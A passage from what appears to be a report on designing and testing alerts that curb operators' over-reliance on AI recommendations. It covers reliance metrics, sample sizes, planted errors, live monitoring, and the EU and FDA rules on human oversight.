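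Retiring flags that operators always dismiss saves them time, but a falling override rate is a poor measure of whether the change worked. If pharmacists override 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 of those 93, the rate falls to 86% even if the pharmacists behave as before. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a hospital whose system produced 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. A redesign reduced the number of alerts by 75%, and staff accepted more of those that remained.

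A hospital that retired alerts based only on override rate would remove the kidney alerts along with the allergy alerts, although clinicians were wrong to override most of the kidney alerts. Reviewers therefore need to check a sample of overrides before retiring an alert. Some alerts need repair instead of removal. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists an alert that fires when a doctor opens a patient's medication list before the pharmacist has finished with it. Correcting the trigger would stop the false alerts and keep the useful ones.

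Grouping alerts has the largest measured effect. DeepCASE, a security system, groups similar sequences of events so an analyst can label a whole group at once. Ndichu and colleagues report that it reduced workload by about 90% and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. They also warn that attackers might insert events to confuse it, and that few systems of any kind have field evidence. In a benefits office, 30 flags caused by one outdated register could become a single question about the register.

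**A fixed daily budget** shows only as many flags as operators have time for, starting with the most valuable. Ndichu and colleagues describe simulated systems that select alerts this way, but not a trial that measured operators' decisions. A budget guards against overload and should raise precision on ordinary days. On a day when the recommending system fails badly, it would hide many real errors, so the software should alert a supervisor when the number of flags jumps. A case may also have no flag only because the budget ran out, so the status line should then state that a flag is waiting.

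### Designs that operators dislike

Asking operators which display they prefer may lead an organisation to choose the wrong remedy. As with the cognitive forcing functions, designs that make people deliberate can reduce over-reliance and still get poorer ratings, according to *Is That Clear?* (2026). Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred and trusted AI models that agreed with them too readily. A display that keeps raising doubts will probably get lower ratings than one that seldom does, regardless of its effect on decisions.

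Operators' dislike of a display still matters because they can turn it off, and then it can't improve their decisions. According to *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, 30 of 48 studies found that alerts from wearable monitors had mainly negative effects, and some hospital staff disabled or avoided the alarms.

Some of the dislike is avoidable. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), people disliked vague phrases such as "AI can make mistakes" and responded well to wording that told them to verify the results, though some wanted more detail on how. Participants in the drone experiment by Das and colleagues more often rated the assistant helpful when it left out what they already knew, and they reported no greater mental demand. Short, specific flags are therefore less likely to irritate people. People will still dislike the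 extra effort of reconsidering a decision, and designers have to justify it by the errors it prevents.

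## Testing the display and monitoring it in use

Operators' ratings are a poor guide to whether a display improves decisions, so an organisation has to measure the decisions. The basic experiment randomly assigns operators to three groups that handle the same cases. One group works without recommendations, one sees the recommendations, and one sees the recommendations with defeaters.

Comparing the group that sees recommendations with defeaters to the group that sees recommendations alone shows what the defeaters add. Comparing the first group to operators working without the system shows whether recommendations with defeaters are better than no system at all. Without that second comparison, an organisation could judge the defeaters a success when they only repair part of the damage done by the recommendations. If there are enough operators, another group could see the same general warning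 on every case, to test whether the content of the defeaters matters.

The researcher should record each operator's answer before and after the recommendation appears. Without the first answer, the researcher can't tell whether the recommendation misled the operator or the operator would have made the same mistake anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which recorded both answers.

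Asking operators for an answer before they see the recommendation is a commit-first design, which tends to reduce over-reliance. If operators will see the recommendation immediately in real work, there will be less over-reliance for defeaters to remove in the test than on the job. One remedy is to ask only half of the operators in each group for a first answer and check whether the other half give similar final answers.

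### What to measure

A designer can learn most of what they need to know about operators' decisions from three measures. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that operators accept, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right recommendations that they reject. The third measure is how often the operator's final answer is right when their first answer differed from the recommendation.

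The table shows invented results for yes-or-no decisions. Each group handled 400 cases, and the recommendation was wrong in 160 of them. Operators' first answers were equally good in every group.

| | Alone | Recommendation | With defeaters | With a general warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | | 72 of 160 (45%) | 48 of 160 (30%) | 48 of 160 (30%) |
| Under-reliance | | 24 of 240 (10%) | 25 of 240 (10%) | 60 of 240 (25%) |
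| Disagreements resolved correctly | | 114 of 160 (71%) | 128 of 160 (80%) | 106 of 160 (66%) |
| Right final answers | 304 (76%) | 304 (76%) | 327 (82%) | 292 (73%) |
| Minutes per case | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Workload rating, 0 to 100 | 55 | 40 | 45 | 48 |
| Right answers per 1,000 cases if 5% of recommendations are wrong | 795 | 882.5 | 886 | 747.5 |

The defeaters and the general warning both cut over-reliance from 45% to 30%, so a study that measured only over-reliance would find no difference between them. But the general warning also led operators to reject a quarter of the right recommendations, and they got fewer answers right than they would have with no warning. Operators who rejected every recommendation would have an over-reliance rate of zero but would be right in only 40% of these cases. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 13 studies measured over-reliance but only eight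 measured under-reliance.

Overall accuracy can mislead too. In the test, operators were right 76% of the time with or without the recommendation, which makes the system look worthless. But if only 5% of its recommendations are wrong in real work, it adds nearly 90 right answers per 1,000 cases. Researchers should report results separately for right and wrong recommendations, then weight them by the error rate in real work. Benk and Miller found that accuracy can also stay the same while people's standard of evidence shifts, so d′ and c are worth calculating as well.

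The table also shows that, per 1,000 cases, the defeaters add 200 minutes (0.2 minutes per case) and 3.5 right answers. If both figures carried over to real work, operators would spend about an extra hour for each additional right answer.

Many recent studies measure two kinds of disagreement separately. Relative self-reliance is how often operators kept their answer when they were right at first and the recommendation was wrong. Relative AI reliance is how often they switched when they were wrong at first and the recommendation was right. In the invented data behind the table, relative self-reliance rises from 77% to 89% with defeaters and to 93% with the general warning. Relative AI reliance stays at 58% with defeaters but falls to 4% with the general warning, because operators given that warning usually keep their first answer even when it is wrong.

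Neither figure includes cases where the operator's first answer and the recommendation were both wrong. These cases are important when evaluating defeaters, because no disagreement prompts the operator to think again. In the example, operators with defeaters accepted 24 fewer wrong recommendations, and ten of that reduction came from cases where their first answer was also wrong. A researcher who looked only at disagreements would miss those ten.

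The plain over-reliance rate has the opposite weakness of overstating how often the system misled operators. Of the 72 wrong recommendations that operators accepted without seeing defeaters, 46 matched a mistake the operator had already made.

Raees and Papangelis also warn against using trust ratings in place of these measures. People may trust a system because it usually agrees with them, and a high rating does not show whether they can tell its right advice from its wrong advice.

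### How many cases a test needs

Suppose that the aim is to detect a fall in over-reliance from 45% to 30%. The usual formula for the number of wrong recommendations in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two over-reliance rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (the test's power). The result is 7.84 × 0.4575 / 0.0225, or about 160 wrong recommendations per group.

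This calculation assumes that the answers are independent. Some operators are more trusting than others, so eight answers from one person carry less information than one answer from each of eight people. Multiplying n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ corrects for this, where m is the number of wrong recommendations each operator sees and ρ is the correlation between one operator's answers. With m = 8 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.7 and the total rises to about 270 answers, which requires 34 operators per group. Showing each operator 20 wrong recommendations would raise the total to about 460 answers but require only 23 operators per group.

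Smaller effects need far more data. Detecting a fall from 45% to 40% takes about 1,530 wrong recommendations per group, even before the correction.

Harm from under-reliance is harder still to detect. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, a rise of only 0.8 percentage points in under-reliance cancels out a 15-point fall in over-reliance. Detecting a rise from 10% to 11% would take nearly 15,000 correct recommendations per group, while detecting a rise from 10% to 25%, like the one the general warning caused, takes about 100. A laboratory test can therefore identify a display that makes people doubt everything, but it can't establish that a promising display does more good than harm, which takes live data, where correct recommendations are plentiful.

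### Planting errors

At a 5% error rate, it would take about 3,200 ordinary cases to produce 160 wrong recommendations. With the correction for correlated answers, each of the 34 operators would have to work through 160 cases to see eight errors. Researchers therefore plant errors, for example eight in a session of 20 cases.

There is little direct evidence on how planting errors affects trust, but related findings suggest that it makes people more careful than they are at work. The life-support students who saw one failure of their aid checked it more thoroughly afterwards, and people are worse at catching errors when automation is highly accurate. An operator who meets eight errors in 20 cases will probably become suspicious, so the test will understate over-reliance. Many published experiments probably share this problem, since they also made errors common.

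Planting wrong recommendations in a test also makes flags look more reliable than they are. At the strict setting from the earlier example, 61% of flags are correct in real work. In a test with 160 wrong and 240 right recommendations, the same detector would flag 96 wrong ones and about five right ones, so 95% of flags would be correct and operators would learn to obey them.

The researcher can restore the precision by adding false flags to about 60 of the correct recommendations, but then flags appear on nearly 40% of cases instead of 5%. No single test can reproduce both the precision and the rarity of flags. Precision is probably more important to preserve, because it determines how much weight an operator should give a flag.

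Some other choices make planted errors more realistic:

- Use errors that the system really made, because invented ones may be easier to spot.
- Leave flags off the errors that the detector misses. At the strict setting, that is 64 of the 160.
- Begin with a run of right recommendations, as Manzey and colleagues did.
- Tell operators beforehand that the system can be wrong, and tell them afterwards which errors were planted, so that they don't hold these against the real system.

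Planting errors in live work is riskier, because someone may act on them. An organisation can reduce the risk by using fictitious cases that the software withdraws as soon as the operator decides. It should never attach a false recommendation to a real patient or applicant. Even with these precautions, frequent tests may lead operators to suspect that any strange case is a test and not take a real one seriously.

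### What short studies miss

A test session lasts an hour or two, while an operator may use a display for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice. Three quarters took place in laboratories or used written scenarios, and the median participant made 28 decisions. An operator who handles 200 cases a day makes that many in about an hour. Only 51 of the trials examined whether the effect of the advice changed with repeated use or lingered after it ended. (An AI tool did the searching and screening, and a researcher corrected its results, so the counts are approximate.)

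Another problem is that the participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and nearly half of the studies used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Experts have knowledge that could help them reject a wrong recommendation or a false flag. They also have habits, deadlines and professional risks that a paid volunteer does not. Results from an hour with lay people could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well the display would work for experts after six months of use.

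Wang and Baiocchi separate four effects that a longer trial can measure. Suppose that all operators see recommendations, and that a trial of flags gives these invented results in its sixth month:

| Operators | Right decisions in month six |
|---|---|
| Never had flags | 80% |
| Saw flags for the first time in month six | 88% |
| Had flags from the start | 83% |
| Had flags for five months, then lost them | 77% |

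The immediate effect of flags is 8 points (88 − 80), the only effect a one-day study would measure. The habituation effect, the change due to repeated use, is −5 points (83 − 88). These two effects add up to the global effect, a gain of 3 points for operators who always have flags over those who never do. The skilling effect is −3 points (77 − 80), so operators who always have flags have become worse at working without them, which would matter whenever the detector broke down.

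Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to measure all four. Some operators always have the display, some never do, and others start or stop using it at different times. A trial with five periods needs ten schedules: always, never, four starting dates and four stopping dates. The design needs many operators because fewer of them contribute to each comparison.

An easier design is to show the display on a random half of each operator's cases, as 52 of the 274 trials did. But habits carry over from one case to the next. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, operators become more inclined to agree with an algorithm the more they see it. If the algorithm is right 95% of the time and constant exposure makes operators 20 percentage points more likely to agree, a long trial of this kind understates the benefit of the advice by 9 percentage points. In another model, operators lose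 patience each time the algorithm is wrong, and the trial overstates the benefit.

Avoiding this bias isn't always worth the extra operators. In the simulations of growing agreement, the double wedge gave the more accurate estimate of the overall effect only with at least about 175 operators when the carry-over was strong, and several thousand when it was weak. These models concern recommendations, and nobody has fitted them to data on flags.

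An organisation with 40 operators can't run the full design. It can randomly choose which operators see flags for several months, then switch the flags off for a week or two to check for lost skills, if a lapse would do little harm. If colleagues discuss cases or share a workload, it should assign whole teams, because operators without flags would otherwise learn from those who have them. It also has to keep the detector and the recommending system unchanged during the trial, or it won't know whether the people or the software caused a change.

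### Running the detector silently

Before operators see any flags, the organisation can run the detector in the background and record what it would have shown. Wang and Baiocchi call this silent deployment. It shows how many flags to expect each day and, once staff have established the right answers for a sample of cases, how many of the flags are false.

During the trial, the software can also silently record the flags that operators without the display would have seen, so that researchers can compare how the two groups handled the same kind of case. At the strict setting, only about 49 of every 1,000 cases have a flag, and differences on the other 951 mostly add noise. Researchers should still analyse the unflagged cases separately, since complacency would show up there.

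### What to log in live use

After launch, the software should record for each decision:

- the recommendation, the version of the system and the operator's final decision
- the strength of the signal, the threshold and whether a flag appeared, with the reason if the software held it back
- which evidence the operator opened, and how long the operator took
- any reason the operator gave for dismissing the flag or rejecting the recommendation
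- the right answer, once someone knows it, and how they found out

The last item matters because organisations find out whether a decision was correct more often in some cases than in others. A benefits office that investigates only rejected applications will not find out which approvals were wrong.

It can take months to learn whether a decision was right, so how thoroughly operators check the automated advice is a useful early indicator. In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, participants who checked the AI's information more thoroughly also chose more suitable applicants. But thorough checking doesn't guarantee a right decision, since some students in the life-support study opened every reading and still missed the conflict.

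| Pattern in the log | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Operators dismiss flags faster and more often, although precision has not changed | Fatigue or habit | Remove repeats, and ask operators about recent dismissals |
| Precision falls, then dismissals rise | Operators have sensibly started to discount the flags | Recalculate the threshold |
| Operators catch fewer errors in unflagged cases | Complacency | Show which checks ran, and review more unflagged cases |
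| Operators reject more right recommendations, with or without flags | General distrust | Make flags more specific, and show operators how often the system is right |
| The number of flags suddenly jumps or drops to zero | A data source or the detector has changed or failed | Alert a supervisor, and run known errors through the detector |

Wang and Baiocchi point out that a benefit may fade either because operators have begun to follow the system uncritically or because they have begun to ignore it. They recommend interviews to find out which. Checking the log first can help distinguish the two, because uncritical operators accept more wrong recommendations, while operators who ignore the system reject more correct ones.

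To detect complacency, an organisation needs someone to check a random sample of unflagged cases without seeing the recommendation. To notice that the share of wrong final decisions among unflagged cases has doubled from 2% to 4%, it needs about 1,140 checked cases from each period. An office that checks 100 a month would need almost a year to collect each sample, so it should monitor how operators check cases in the meantime.

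It also helps to decide before launch what would justify switching the flags off. The threshold formula gives one rule. If a flag is worth showing only when the chance of error is above 13%, flags whose precision stays below 13% do more harm than good.

### Legal requirements in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many used in hiring, public benefits and medicine. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can do so effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

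Article 14 does not require providers to show evidence against a recommendation, to measure over-reliance or to keep it below a particular level. A screen that shows an official only a fraud label would probably fall short, because nobody can sensibly interpret or override a bare label. But a provider might argue that training and a general warning are enough to make people aware of automation bias, even though general warnings have a weak record of changing decisions. Article 26 also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

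None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, sets two start dates for these articles:

| Type of high-risk system | Start date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The requirements will apply to systems already in use before these dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The regulation amended many parts of the Act, so providers should work from the consolidated text. The European Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which may clarify what Article 14 requires of a display.

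An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, already applies. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions with legal effects "based solely on automated processing", with some exceptions. Kupfer and colleagues argue that human oversight has to involve active checking, not just passive approval. On that reading, a log in which officials approve nearly every recommendation within seconds is evidence of a legal problem as well as automation bias.

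### US guidance on clinical decision support

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that helps with diagnosis or treatment as a medical device unless it meets four conditions that Congress set in 2016. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support health professionals rather than patients. It must also let those professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

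The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. It is not binding, and developers may meet the conditions in other ways. For the condition on independent review, the FDA recommends describing in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm, and showing what is known and unknown about the patient, including "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values". A notice that a value is missing is an undercutting defeater, so the FDA comes close to recommending that developers show one kind of defeater. It also advises putting the most relevant information first to avoid overload.

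The guidance mentions only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases", and does not call for rebutting defeaters or for a trial of how operators respond to errors. Software that fails the conditions is still legal, but the FDA's rules for medical devices apply to it.

Urgent decisions are an exception. The FDA, citing a 2004 conference paper, considers that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. It also considers them unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, so software for time-critical decisions cannot meet the condition on independent review. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency has not defined "time critical". The agency's examples suggest where the line falls: a tool that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk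 can fall outside device regulation, while one that predicts an event within 24 hours cannot. Adding defeaters to the second tool would not change its status.
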